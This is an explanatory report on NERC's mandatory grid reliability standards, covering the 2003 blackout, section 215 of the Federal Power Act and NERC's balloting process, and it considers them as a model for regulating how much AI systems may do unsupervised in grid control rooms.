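# Mandatory NERC reliability standards as a model for overseeing AI autonomy

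## What is NERC, and what do self-regulation and AI autonomy mean here?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a private non-profit organisation, funded by the electricity industry, that writes and enforces reliability rules for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. In the United States, a federal agency called the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC and must approve each rule before it takes effect. Congress created this arrangement in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in North American history. Several authors, companies and officials have since proposed similar industry bodies for artificial intelligence. Experience with regulating the grid is relevant to whether a body like NERC could decide how much an AI system may do unsupervised in critical infrastructure such as power, water and gas.

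### How the grid works

Power plants have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it, because the grid itself stores almost none. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, a study of NERC by the law professors Macey, Welton and Wiseman, describes matching supply to use, at all times and under all conditions, as the core of reliability work. If supply falls short, the large generators, which spin in step with one another, slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 60 cycles per second. A large enough drop can damage machinery, so generators disconnect for protection, which makes the shortage worse.

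NERC's rules cover the bulk power system, which consists of the connected high-voltage lines, the large generators and the control systems that run them. They don't cover local distribution lines, where most power cuts happen. When a branch brings down one of those lines, one neighbourhood loses power until a crew arrives. Failures in the bulk power system are rarer but can spread over several states.

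Power failures spread because utilities have connected their systems. Generating stations began to interconnect as early as 1892 so that they could back each other up, and in 1927 utilities in Pennsylvania and New Jersey formed the first official power pool. A utility that loses a plant can draw power from its neighbours in the same interconnection, but their failures can also affect it. When a heavily loaded line drops out of service, its power shifts immediately to the remaining lines, whoever owns them. Some of those lines may then become overloaded and drop out too. Macey and colleagues compare the effect to a traffic jam, although drivers have time to turn off the road.

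Certified operators in control rooms across each interconnection watch the flows of power, tell plants to produce more or less, and order lines in and out of service. They work in minutes, or in seconds at best. Protective relays measure the current and voltage on a line and trip its circuit breakers when the readings pass a set value. They do this in fractions of a second, which is too fast for a person, so machines on the grid have long acted without human approval. Engineers choose a relay's response in advance and can read it from the settings, but they mostly have to infer a machine-learning system's response from tests.

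### NERC before it had legal power

NERC began as an alternative to federal law. In 1965 a blackout cut power to much of the Northeast for about thirteen hours, and President Johnson and Congress began to consider federal oversight of reliability. A 1967 bill would have extended the authority of the Federal Power Commission, the agency that later became FERC. Utilities opposed the bill, arguing that such a diverse industry had better-informed expertise than a government scheme could supply and could act as its own critic. They offered to set up their own council. In June 1968 twelve regional and area utility organisations signed the agreement that created the National Electric Reliability Council, as NERC was first called.

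The council encouraged regions to work together, passed information among them and to the commission, reviewed what they did, and drew up technical criteria. It could not fine anyone and relied on peer pressure, which the industry's business model strongly supported for some time. Each utility held a monopoly in its territory, so customers and state regulators knew whom to blame for a power cut. Utilities recovered their spending on reliability, plus a profit, through customers' rates. A careless utility could also bring down its neighbours' systems, so every company had a reason to watch the others.

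A second large blackout, in New York City in July 1977, changed little. According to NERC's own chronology, it led to the first reliability provisions in federal legislation, which allowed the government to propose voluntary standards, but the government never used that power. When NERC studied its role in the same period, its board decided that NERC should stay voluntary and have no sanctions against members.

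Competition then weakened the bargain. A 1978 law required utilities to buy power from certain small independent producers, and from 1992 Congress and FERC opened the transmission lines to outside generators. Independent generators have no captive customers to cover the cost of extra reliability, so a company that followed an expensive guideline could lose business to one that did not. NERC's rules could also now hurt its members' rivals. In 1997 a group of power marketers filed a complaint that NERC's "tagging" requirements let utilities discriminate against competitive power. Macey and colleagues leave room for two compatible readings of the utilities' worries about newcomers: the shared interest that held the voluntary system together may have been fading, or the incumbents may have been calling a commercial threat a reliability problem.

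In 1996 a local transmission outage in Idaho spread across the western grid and cut power to two million people in fourteen states, Canada and Mexico. A federal task force convened the following year concluded that the voluntary system was "clearly unsustainable". It wanted reliability institutions to be independent of commercial interests, and it recommended that FERC oversee a self-regulating organisation, perhaps a reformed NERC, with stronger enforcement powers.

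By then NERC also wanted enforceable rules, provided that it wrote them. Its president had been writing to members of Congress and their staff since 1991 to oppose proposals to put FERC in charge of reliability. In 1999 NERC led a group of industry stakeholders that agreed on draft legislation for mandatory standards and a single official reliability organisation. In anticipation, it began to replace its board of industry stakeholders with an independent one. The federal task force and the industry's own council had agreed on the outline of the legislation, but Congress had still not enacted it by the time of the August 2003 blackout.

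### Voluntary, supervised and direct regulation

In its first decades, NERC was an example of voluntary self-regulation, in which companies agree on rules for themselves and no law compels them to comply. A member that ignores the rules risks its reputation and perhaps the goodwill of its neighbours, but faces no penalty.

Under supervised self-regulation, a private industry body writes the rules, a government agency must approve them, and the law makes them binding on the whole industry. NERC has worked this way since FERC certified it in 2006. A better-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves) under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, highlights compulsory membership, industry funding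 and a supervising agency that can direct or veto what the body does. The body enforces its own rules, and a member that objects can appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. Congress has used the same design for futures trading and horse racing.

In direct regulation, the agency's own staff write and enforce the rules. FERC also regulates this way. Since 1935, federal law has given it (or its predecessor) authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity between states, with no private body between the agency and the companies. A utility may thus deal directly with FERC when it sells power across a state line, and with NERC, under FERC's supervision, when it has to keep the lines from overloading.

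Legal scholars place self-regulation on a continuum, and some would call NERC quasi-governmental because it works so closely with FERC. Macey and colleagues still treat it as a self-regulatory organisation because the law requires FERC to defer to NERC's technical expertise and the system's private layers are much larger than its public one. Government supervision also varies in strength. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the bodies it oversees, including FINRA, whereas FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a given matter but cannot write the standard itself. A "FINRA for AI" would therefore give the government rather different powers from a "NERC for AI".

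Technical difficulty alone also does not show that an industry needs a private body. Thomas, who favours one for AI, concedes that Congress could in theory give a direct regulator the same advantages, namely industry funding, salaries above the civil-service scale, faster procedures and industry experts on its committees. But he argues that in practice Congress does not write such laws for agencies, while it has repeatedly written them for self-regulatory organisations. His argument depends on how Congress behaves, so it would be much weaker if Congress began writing such laws for agencies.

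### How much an AI system may do alone

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) measures an AI agent's autonomy by how far its designers let it work without user involvement. For a control room, it is more useful to define autonomy narrowly, as the range of actions an AI system may take without a person approving each one.

Suppose on a hot afternoon a transmission line is carrying nearly as much power as it safely can. The remedy is to lower output at a plant on one side of the line and raise it at a plant on the other.

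At the lowest level, the AI advises. It detects the trend, works out which two plants to adjust and by how much, and displays a recommendation. The control-room operator decides what to do and gives the instructions in the usual way. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, describes this kind of decision support, with machine-learning tools giving operators real-time insights and recommendations so they can decide faster.

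At the next level up, the AI prepares the instructions to both plants and sends them once the operator approves. The operator still controls whether they are sent, but now checks an answer instead of finding one. That check is valuable if the operator has ten minutes and can see why the system chose those plants, but it may be worth very little if the operator has only ten seconds and a single button, even though the formal level of autonomy is the same.

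At the third level, the AI sends the instructions itself, within limits that people have set beforehand. For example, the limits might allow changes of up to 50 megawatts at only four named plants, forbid cutting off customers, and return control to the operator if the line keeps heating up. The operator learns of the action as it happens or afterwards, so the human decision comes earlier, when someone chooses the limits.

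Feng and colleagues use a finer scale, with five levels named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts this scale to rate the risk of a company's in-house agents, traces the general idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The name "approver" can mislead, because the agent asks for approval only in specified risky situations and otherwise proceeds by itself. On the grid, that would already count as acting alone within limits, so a utility that reported "human approval" would tell its regulator little unless it also said which actions needed approval.

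Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, and this is their most important argument for regulation. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A program that can only do arithmetic may run unattended all day and do little harm. The same may be true of a control-room AI that can read measurements but cannot operate the breakers. A rule-maker can therefore restrict which equipment an AI can control, or what it may do with that equipment without asking, and the two restrictions guard against different mistakes.

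### Approving a model and approving a use

If autonomy is a choice made for each application, a regulator cannot settle it by examining the model alone. Thomas would have the companies that develop the most capable AI put each model through a set of safety evaluations before deploying it, even internally. A developer whose model passed could release it, but a utility would still have to decide whether to let the model summarise maintenance records, recommend changes in output or send instructions to power plants, all of which the same model could do.

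Approving a use means assessing a particular system in a particular place, including which decisions it takes, on which equipment, within what limits and under whose supervision. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would meet part of this need. An outside body would issue them to describe how an agent behaves. Feng and colleagues define an agent as a model together with its tools and setting, so a certificate would cover more than the model. But it would go to the agent's developer, who may know little about the substation where the agent is used.

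Each kind of approval misses risks that the other would catch. Thomas would for now apply his scheme to organisations with a model trained on at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market meet. A small system that a utility trained on its own grid data would almost certainly fall far below that threshold, but it could still overload a line. No utility, however, is equipped to test whether a general-purpose model has dangerous hacking skills, which may require security clearances as well as scarce expertise.

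The two approvals also bind different companies. Model approval applies to the developer, while use approval applies mainly to the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work. NERC has authority over the owners, users and operators of the bulk power system. That includes a utility that installs an AI system in its control room, but not a company that only supplies the model.

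## How did the 2003 blackout turn voluntary guidelines into law?

On 14 August 2003, NERC still had no legal authority over the companies that ran the grid. A few minutes after four that afternoon, a failure that had begun in northern Ohio spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario. It cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some US customers had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

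The next day President Bush and Prime Minister Chrétien ordered a joint investigation. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructed the afternoon from relay data, telephone transcripts, interviews and computer models.

### An ordinary hot day

FirstEnergy, a group of utilities, controlled the grid in northern Ohio. Its Reliability Coordinator, the organisation with the widest real-time view of the region, was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw 37 such control areas between Manitoba and Kentucky. The utility to the south, American Electric Power (AEP), had a different Reliability Coordinator, PJM. Trouble on a line between the two utilities therefore concerned four control rooms.

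NERC's operating policies were based on the N-1 ("N minus one") criterion, which requires that the grid be able to lose its most important line or generator at any moment without a cascade of failures. After such a loss, control-room operators have 30 minutes to restore the margin, because another failure could come at any time. They can change the output of power plants, and if that is not enough, they must shed load, which means cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest.

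The weather and the demand for power were unremarkable for August. The temperature reached 87°F (31°C), and FirstEnergy's demand peaked at 12,165 megawatts, below its record of 13,299. Investigators modelled the grid as it stood at 15:05 and found that it could still survive any one of more than 800 possible failures. The Task Force concluded that no electrical condition before that time, such as low voltage or an idle power plant, had directly caused the blackout. But it also found that the area around Cleveland and Akron was prone to voltage problems, and that FirstEnergy had not done the studies it needed to understand them.

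### Two control rooms lose their view

MISO's problems started at about 12:15, when its state estimator, a program that combines measurements into one consistent picture of the grid, produced an unusable result because it still counted a failed line in Indiana as working. To fix this, an analyst switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes and corrected the entry. He had a good result by 13:00 but forgot to switch the timer back on before going to lunch.

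When staff noticed the problem at about 14:40, the program failed again because its model still showed a southern Ohio line in service that had tripped on a tree at 14:02. The line was in PJM's territory, and MISO did not telephone PJM to check until about 15:29. MISO's tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

At 13:31, FirstEnergy lost Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt generator on Lake Erie. The unit tripped when its operator tried to raise its output of reactive power, which supports voltage and does not travel far. The grid was still secure, but FirstEnergy now had to import more power over its lines, and it did not analyse how a further loss would affect the grid.

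FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and nothing in the system warned anyone that it had. Control-room operators cannot watch every reading, so they rely on alarms to know when a line trips or a voltage leaves its limits. At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed. Its programs, including the stalled alarm software, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

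The computers paged FirstEnergy's technical staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not check this with the control room. The rest of the system went on sending mostly accurate data to MISO and AEP, so they received better information about FirstEnergy's grid than its own operators did.

### Trees and telephone calls

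At 15:05:41 the Harding-Chamberlin line, one of the 345,000-volt lines that fed Cleveland, touched a tree and tripped while carrying 44% of its rated load. The Hanna-Juniper line hit a tree at 15:32:03, at 88% of its rating, and Star-South Canton followed at 15:41:35, at 93% of its emergency rating. Lines sag as they heat up, but these three failed within their limits because trees had grown into the space that FirstEnergy should have kept clear. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

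FirstEnergy's operators received several warnings by phone. AEP called at 14:32 to ask about a brief trip on the Star-South Canton line. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it and saw no problem, and gave the same answer when AEP called again at 15:19. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times about voltage swings, and at 15:46 warned that the plant might soon disconnect. FirstEnergy's staff still suspected a fault elsewhere. "AEP must have lost some major stuff," one of them said. At about 15:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

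The other control rooms did not find a remedy either. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to arrange a cut of 350 megawatts in scheduled power transfers to relieve the Star-South Canton line. That procedure usually takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the line failed six minutes after the request. Investigators calculated that the cut would hardly have helped, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. Only cutting off customers around Cleveland would have relieved the line.

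### Seven minutes

At 15:39 the smaller 138,000-volt lines around Cleveland and Akron began to fail under the extra load, and sixteen failed in all. At 16:05:57 another large line, Sammis-Star, tripped without touching a tree. A protective relay had measured very high current and low voltage, which usually indicate a short circuit somewhere down the line but in this case came from an overload. The relay could not distinguish between the two, so it opened the circuit as its settings required.

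The Task Force treated this as the point after which the blackout could not be averted. It estimated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by shedding 1,500 megawatts of load in the Cleveland-Akron area beforehand. That was more than a fifth of the area's demand, so an operator would have needed to be very sure of the danger. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for shedding the load and did not try to shed it manually.

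Two more large lines across Ohio tripped at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06. Power that had been flowing from Michigan into Ontario reversed direction to feed Cleveland and Toledo. At about 16:10:38 the last paths from the west broke, and a surge ran from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario, around Lake Erie, towards Detroit. The surge triggered relays as a fault would, and they cut those lines too. Within seconds the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. It had too little generation to meet its demand, and it broke into smaller islands. Most of New England balanced its own supply and demand and stayed on. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

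Relays of the kind that opened the Sammis-Star line tripped thirteen other important lines in under five minutes. They all worked as set, but investigators concluded that they spread the blackout further and faster and left no time for people to intervene.

### Seven violations and no penalty

A NERC team compared these events with NERC's own policies and identified seven violations.

| Organisation | What it failed to do | NERC policy |
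|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Return the grid to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing Harding-Chamberlin | 2 (transmission) |
| FirstEnergy | Warn neighbouring systems of the emergency | 5 (emergencies) |
| FirstEnergy | Use its analysis tools to assess the state of the grid | 4 (monitoring) and 5 |
| FirstEnergy | Give its operators equipment that would alert them to important changes | 4 |
| MISO | Notify other Reliability Coordinators of possible trouble | 9 (Reliability Coordinators) |
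| MISO | Use real-time data for real-time operations | 9 |
| MISO and PJM | Agree on procedures for a limit violation that one saw in the other's area | 9 |

NERC's policies were still voluntary, so it could not fine any of the companies involved or require a company that failed an audit to correct the problems auditors had found. MISO, the Reliability Coordinator for FirstEnergy, also lacked the authority over FirstEnergy that NERC's policies called for, because the company had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners.

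Some of the policies were also too vague to enforce. Policy 9 gave so little detail on joint procedures that investigators could not say exactly which requirement MISO and PJM had broken. NERC and the industry knew some of the wording was loose but had been slow to tighten it. The Task Force put much of the responsibility on the companies, because they drafted and voted on the standards, and NERC had "no structural independence from the industry it represents".

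The Task Force made 46 recommendations. It called the first, "Make reliability standards mandatory and enforceable, with penalties for noncompliance", the single most important. It asked Congress to do this by enacting the reliability provisions of two energy bills, H.R. 6 and S. 2095. It also recommended funding NERC independently of the companies NERC oversaw and requiring every company operating in the bulk power system to join its regional reliability council.

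### What binding rules could have changed

The Task Force wrote cautiously that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout". How likely that is depends on which of the blackout's causes one considers.

In 2003 NERC had no standard on trees near power lines. FirstEnergy cleared its lines on a five-year cycle, as many utilities did, and flew over them twice a year. A consultant's study for the investigation found that this practice was about average for the industry and that the average was not good enough. Even if Congress had made every existing policy binding that summer, the trees would still have been there. The remedy was a new rule stricter than what most utilities were already doing, and such a rule may be hard to pass in a body whose members vote on its standards.

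Binding rules could do more about preparation. FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training for emergencies, and their control room, unlike many others, had no wall map showing which lines were out. An auditor can find such gaps before an emergency, and the risk of a fine gives a company a reason to fix them. But FirstEnergy's operators broke the 30-minute rule without knowing that they had lost a line, so the threat of a penalty could only have helped earlier, by pushing the company to buy better tools and train people to doubt an alarm system that goes silent.

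Rules could have dealt with the consequences of the software fault better than with the fault itself, because a standard could not require a utility to remove a defect that nobody had found. FirstEnergy had run the system since 1995, with its last major update in 1998, and had already decided to replace it. Alarms had failed before, but the company said that this type of failure was new to its staff. Staff learned only that night, on a call with the manufacturer, that they would have to shut down and restart the whole system. A standard could require an independent signal when alarms stop, or a check with the control room after each restart.

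Some of the damage involved no breach of the guidelines. The relays that spread the cascade operated as engineers had set them. The investigators thought the settings across the region might not be entirely appropriate, and noted that nobody had designed them to work together against a cascade. A rule on relay settings helps only once engineers know which settings are safer, and they learned much of that from the blackout.

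### Congress acts

The US and Canadian governments published the final report on 5 April 2004 (U.S. Department of Energy, *U.S.-Canada Task Force Presents Final Report on Blackout of August 2003*, 2004). They then extended the Task Force's mandate by a year to follow up its recommendations (*Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk*, 2004). The main recommendation needed an act of Congress, which did not become law until 8 August 2005, nearly two years after the blackout.

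Section 1211 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Its text is in the U.S. Code under *Electric reliability* (2014). *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) describes the design as a novel combination of industry self-regulation and technical expertise with significant federal oversight. The design was new to electricity, but the securities industry already used it.

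### Who must comply

Subsection (a) defines the bulk power system and its reliable operation, which is the aim of the standards. Reliable operation means running the grid within its limits so that a sudden disturbance or an unexpected equipment failure does not lead to "instability, uncontrolled separation, or cascading failures". The 14 August blackout closely matches that description of failure. Sudden disturbances include cyberattacks, and a reliability standard may include cybersecurity protection.

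Under subsection (b), every user, owner and operator of the bulk power system must comply with the standards. This includes federal, state and city-owned utilities and many rural cooperatives, which are otherwise largely exempt from FERC's authority. Blackouts can spread across the boundaries of city-owned systems, so exempting those systems would have left gaps in the law's coverage. But the maker of FirstEnergy's alarm software would not have come under the law merely by selling it. Subsection (k) excludes Alaska and Hawaii, which have no power lines to the other states.

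### What the organisation must look like

Subsection (c) creates the legal role of electric reliability organization. Anyone may apply, but FERC may certify only one applicant. The applicant must show that it can develop and enforce standards that provide an adequate level of reliability. It must also have rules that:

- keep it independent of the users, owners and operators of the grid, while giving them fair representation in the choice of directors and balanced decision-making in committees;
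- share its costs fairly among end users of electricity;
- provide fair and impartial procedures for penalties;
- give the public notice and a chance to comment, with due process, openness and a balance of interests;
- commit it to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico.

The independence requirement only partly addresses the Task Force's main criticism of the old NERC, because companies still help choose the directors and sit on the committees. Congress tried to stop any one group from controlling the organisation, but accepted that people from the industry would do much of the work. Under a note to the Act, the organisation is not a department or agency of the US government.

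### Who writes a standard, and who approves it

Subsection (d) divides the power to make rules between the electric reliability organization and FERC. The organization files a proposed standard with FERC. FERC may approve the standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". The standard takes effect only when FERC approves it.

In making that judgment, FERC must give "due weight" to the organisation's technical expertise. This clause gave legal force to the argument from expertise, which Macey and colleagues count among NERC's original grounds for self-regulation. But Congress barred FERC from deferring on how a standard would affect competition, a question the power marketers had raised in their 1997 complaint.

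A regional body that covers a whole interconnection, such as the western grid, gets similar deference. If it proposes a standard for its own interconnection, the central organisation must presume the proposal is sound unless someone shows otherwise.

When FERC disapproves of a standard, in whole or in part, it must remand it, or send it back for further consideration. FERC cannot correct the text itself. Its other option is to order NERC to submit a new or modified standard that "addresses a specific matter".

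If NERC proposes a distance between power lines and trees that FERC considers too short, FERC can reject the standard and explain why. It can also order NERC to submit a standard on safe clearances. If FERC still considers the new distance too short, it can reject that standard too, but it cannot set its own figure and make it law. Until the two agree, utilities follow the old standard, or none if the subject is new, so rejecting a weak standard is a slow way for FERC to get a stronger one.

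These provisions do not settle how detailed FERC's orders may be. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC* (2023) points out that FERC comes close to rewriting a standard if it orders one on a specific matter and prescribes exactly how to treat that matter, but that it has little way to press for a strong standard if it may only name the subject. How much detail FERC may prescribe also bears on whether Congress may lawfully give a private body this role.

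Congress gave FERC more power over NERC as an organisation than over the technical content of its standards, where it better protected the industry's control. Under subsection (f), NERC must submit changes to its own rules, such as those on its procedures, to FERC for approval, and FERC may also propose changes itself.

Standards can also conflict with FERC-approved rules for the organisations that run regional grids and markets. The organisation then keeps following its existing rule until FERC finds a conflict, orders a change and the change takes effect, so it should not have to guess which of two federal obligations to follow.

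### Penalties and appeals

Subsection (e) gave NERC the power, which it had lacked in 2003, to penalise a user, owner or operator that violates an approved standard. NERC must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. It must then file the penalty and the record of the case with FERC, and the penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after the filing.

The company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, and FERC may also open one itself. A review does not suspend the penalty unless FERC orders it. FERC can confirm, cancel or change the penalty, or send the case back, but it cannot rewrite the standard that the penalty enforces. A company that loses at FERC can take the case to a federal court of appeals, as with FERC's other orders.

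The size of the penalty must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and reflect the company's efforts to fix the problem promptly. The law also allows non-monetary sanctions, including limits on a company's activities.

FERC can order compliance and impose penalties without waiting for NERC, even against a company that is about to commit a violation. It can also act against NERC itself. NERC may delegate enforcement to Regional Entities if they have an independent board, a balanced board of stakeholders or a mixture of the two.

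### What the law leaves out

Congress defined reliability standards to exclude any requirement to enlarge existing facilities or build new transmission lines or power plants. Subsection (i) also bars NERC and FERC from ordering new capacity under this section or setting standards for the adequacy or safety of electric service. Those decisions largely remain with the states, which may regulate reliability in their own territory as long as they do not contradict a federal standard. Only New York has express permission to set stricter rules, as long as they do not make other states less reliable.

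Cleveland and its surroundings had limited generation and depended on a few large lines. Under section 215, NERC could require FirstEnergy to study that weakness, keep enough reserve for the loss of a line, and cut off customers if the reserve ran out, but it could not require FirstEnergy to build another line. The Task Force believed that FirstEnergy could have run the existing grid safely, so better operation might have been enough in 2003. Subsection (g) requires NERC to assess the adequacy of the grid periodically. If a region has too few plants or lines, NERC can report the shortage, but others must decide whether to build.

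### From the Act to the first binding standards

The law gave FERC 180 days to issue detailed rules, and FERC issued Order No. 672 on 3 February 2006, one day before the deadline. The order set out how an applicant could win certification and how FERC would judge a standard. A standard should have a technically sound method, say clearly who must do what, and include a measure auditors can use to tell whether a company has complied. FERC also warned that it would not accept a "lowest common denominator" that protected reliability poorly for the sake of agreement. Each of these points addressed a weakness investigators had found in the policies of 2003.

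NERC applied for the role in April 2006, and FERC certified it on 20 July. NERC had also asked FERC to approve its existing standards, which it had rewritten from its old operating policies. In Order No. 693, issued on 16 March 2007, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards but told NERC to improve 56 of the approved standards. It withheld approval of the other 24 until NERC supplied more information.

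FERC therefore chose to enforce many standards it considered unfinished rather than send them back and leave the grid under voluntary rules for longer. One approved standard required utilities to manage vegetation around transmission lines of 200,000 volts and above, which would have covered the three lines that hit trees in Ohio.

The 83 standards became the first binding rules on 18 June 2007, three years and ten months after the blackout. Congress took nearly two years of that time, and FERC and NERC took just over 22 months.

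Even this pace depended on earlier work by the industry and the government. NERC already had staff, regional councils and written policies, and the industry's draft legislation dated from 1999. Congress mostly had to decide whether to pass a known plan, and FERC could start from existing standards. A new body in an industry without these things would have to create them first and would probably need more time.

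### Adoption in Canada

The blackout affected both the United States and Canada. The Task Force wanted mandatory standards in both countries, "backed by appropriate government oversight", according to the official press release quoted in *Final Blackout Report Released Today*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem. But FERC has no power in Canada, where the provinces regulate most of the electricity system. In Section 215, Congress could only urge the President to negotiate agreements with Canada and Mexico, and require the certified organisation to seek recognition there.

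Each Canadian province gives NERC's standards legal force in its own way. Ontario had made compliance compulsory through its electricity market rules before Congress acted, and a new NERC standard takes effect there unless the provincial regulator intervenes. In British Columbia, Alberta and Québec, a provincial regulator reviews standards and decides whether to adopt them. The same NERC standard can therefore become binding at different times or in different forms on two sides of a border, even where a transmission line crosses it.

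## How is a grid reliability standard written, and how long does it take?

Most of the standards that became binding in 2007 were old NERC policies in new wording. NERC writes newer ones under its Standard Processes Manual, which FERC has approved. The companies that must obey a standard help draft it and vote on it before it goes to NERC's board and then to FERC. In 2014 NERC completed its own steps for a physical security standard in eleven weeks. A recent revision of that standard took about three and a half years to reach the board.

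### From a request to a draft

A project begins with a standard authorization request, a short document that describes a risk to the grid and what a new or changed standard should do about it. Anyone may submit one. The Standards Committee, an elected industry body, decides whether to accept it and usually invites comments on its scope.

The request limits what the drafters may do. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) describes a project that began in May 2023 after large groups of solar plants had cut their output at the same time. Companies did not have to report such events, because the reporting thresholds suited large conventional generators. Some companies asked the drafters to change a related standard to match. The drafters replied that this was outside their scope and needed a new request.

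The committee appoints a drafting team, made up mostly of engineers and compliance staff from the industry. The team writes the requirements, each of which applies to a certain type of company. It also writes an implementation plan, which gives companies time to prepare, and it rates how serious each kind of violation would be. The industry votes separately on the standard and the plan, but its poll on the ratings is not binding.

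### Comments and ballots

NERC normally posts a draft for 45 days of comment and holds the vote during the last ten days. The drafting team then answers the comments and revises the text. If the vote failed, or if the team makes substantial changes, NERC posts the revised draft and holds another vote.

The physical security standard requires owners of transmission lines to identify and protect any of their substations that could bring down the grid if an attacker disabled them. In December 2022, after more reports of attacks, FERC told NERC to examine whether the standard was adequate. NERC found that companies were assessing the risk inconsistently, and a team drafted stricter rules for how to assess it. NERC reported 11.67% support in the first ballot, which closed in July 2024. Support rose in later ballots to 47.37%, 57.27% and finally 79.21% in May 2026.

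Some companies objected to the cost of repeating the assessment every 36 months, because those with no critical substations had previously been allowed 60. The drafters kept the 36-month interval, so the long negotiation did not weaken the rule, at least on that point.

After a successful vote, NERC holds a ten-day final ballot in which earlier votes stand unless members change them. Since 2023, the drafters have been able to skip the final ballot if the previous one reached 85% approval, they have answered the comments and tried in good faith to resolve objections, and they plan no further changes. In January 2026, the solar reporting standard reached 91.37% and needed no final ballot, while a cybersecurity standard reached 84.33% and needed one.

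### How NERC counts the votes

NERC groups voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers. A company and its affiliates may hold only one membership in each segment, according to NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026). But a large utility can vote in four segments if it owns transmission lines, supplies customers, generates power and trades power.

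Under the manual, a standard needs responses from at least 75% of the companies that joined the ballot pool, and at least two-thirds of the weighted vote must be in favour. Abstentions count as responses but are left out of the weighted vote, as are "no" votes without a comment.

A segment with ten or more counted votes has a weight of 1, however many members it has. A smaller segment has a weight of 0.1 for each vote, so six voters give it a weight of 0.6. NERC multiplies each segment's weight by the share of its votes in favour, adds up the results and divides by the total weight:

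support = sum of (weight × share in favour) ÷ sum of weights

In this invented example, 400 companies join a pool to vote on a rule that would be expensive for power plants. Thirty abstain, 34 do not respond, and the other 336 vote as follows.

| Segment | Yes | No | Weight | Share in favour | Weighted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 60 | 20 | 1.0 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Regional grid operators | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 83% | 0.50 |
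| Utilities that supply customers | 54 | 18 | 1.0 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Utilities that depend on others' lines | 12 | 4 | 1.0 | 75% | 0.75 |
| Generators | 40 | 60 | 1.0 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Brokers and marketers | 20 | 30 | 1.0 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Large customers | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.10 |
| Small customers | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.20 |
| Government bodies | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.20 |
| Regional Entities | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 100% | 0.60 |
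| Total | 202 | 134 | 6.8 | | 4.65 |

The response rate is 91.5%, well above the quorum. Support is 4.65 ÷ 6.8, or 68.4%, so the standard passes. Counting every vote equally would have given 60% support, because generators are the largest group and mostly oppose the standard.

To block this standard, opponents need more than a third of the total weight, or about 2.27. Any three of the five full-weight segments could block it if all their members voted no. Generators and marketers would need support from at least one other segment, even if they all voted no. Customers, government bodies, regional grid operators and Regional Entities have a combined weight of only 1.8, so they could not block a standard that the other five segments all supported.

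A single vote can still count for more in a small segment. If twelve generators switched from yes to no, support would fall to 66.6% and the standard would fail. If instead two more large customers voted no, support would fall to 66.4%, because each would add 0.1 to the total weight. A few newcomers, such as data centre owners, could therefore decide a close ballot, but they could not win one on their own.

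### The board, FERC and the waiting period

NERC's board consists of independent trustees and NERC's chief executive. The board may adopt or reject the text the industry approved, but may not edit it. If the board adopts the standard, NERC files it with FERC, which can approve or remand it.

FERC still often approves a standard and orders improvements at the same time, as it did with the first binding standards in 2007. In June 2025, for example, it approved a rule requiring utilities to monitor traffic inside the networks of their most important control systems. It also gave NERC about a year to extend the rule to certain access-control systems outside those networks.

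After a standard is approved, its implementation plan allows time before enforcement because companies may have to buy equipment or change procedures. According to the Troutman Energy Report, NERC asked FERC in July 2024 to approve eleven cybersecurity standards. FERC approved them in March 2026, but they will not take effect until 2028 because of a 24-month implementation period. Until then, a utility that adopts new technology may have to follow rules that NERC has already rewritten.

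### What happens when the industry votes no

FERC can set a deadline for NERC to file a standard. In March 2014, about a year after gunfire damaged transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose the first physical security standard. NERC shortened the comment and ballot periods and filed after 77 days.

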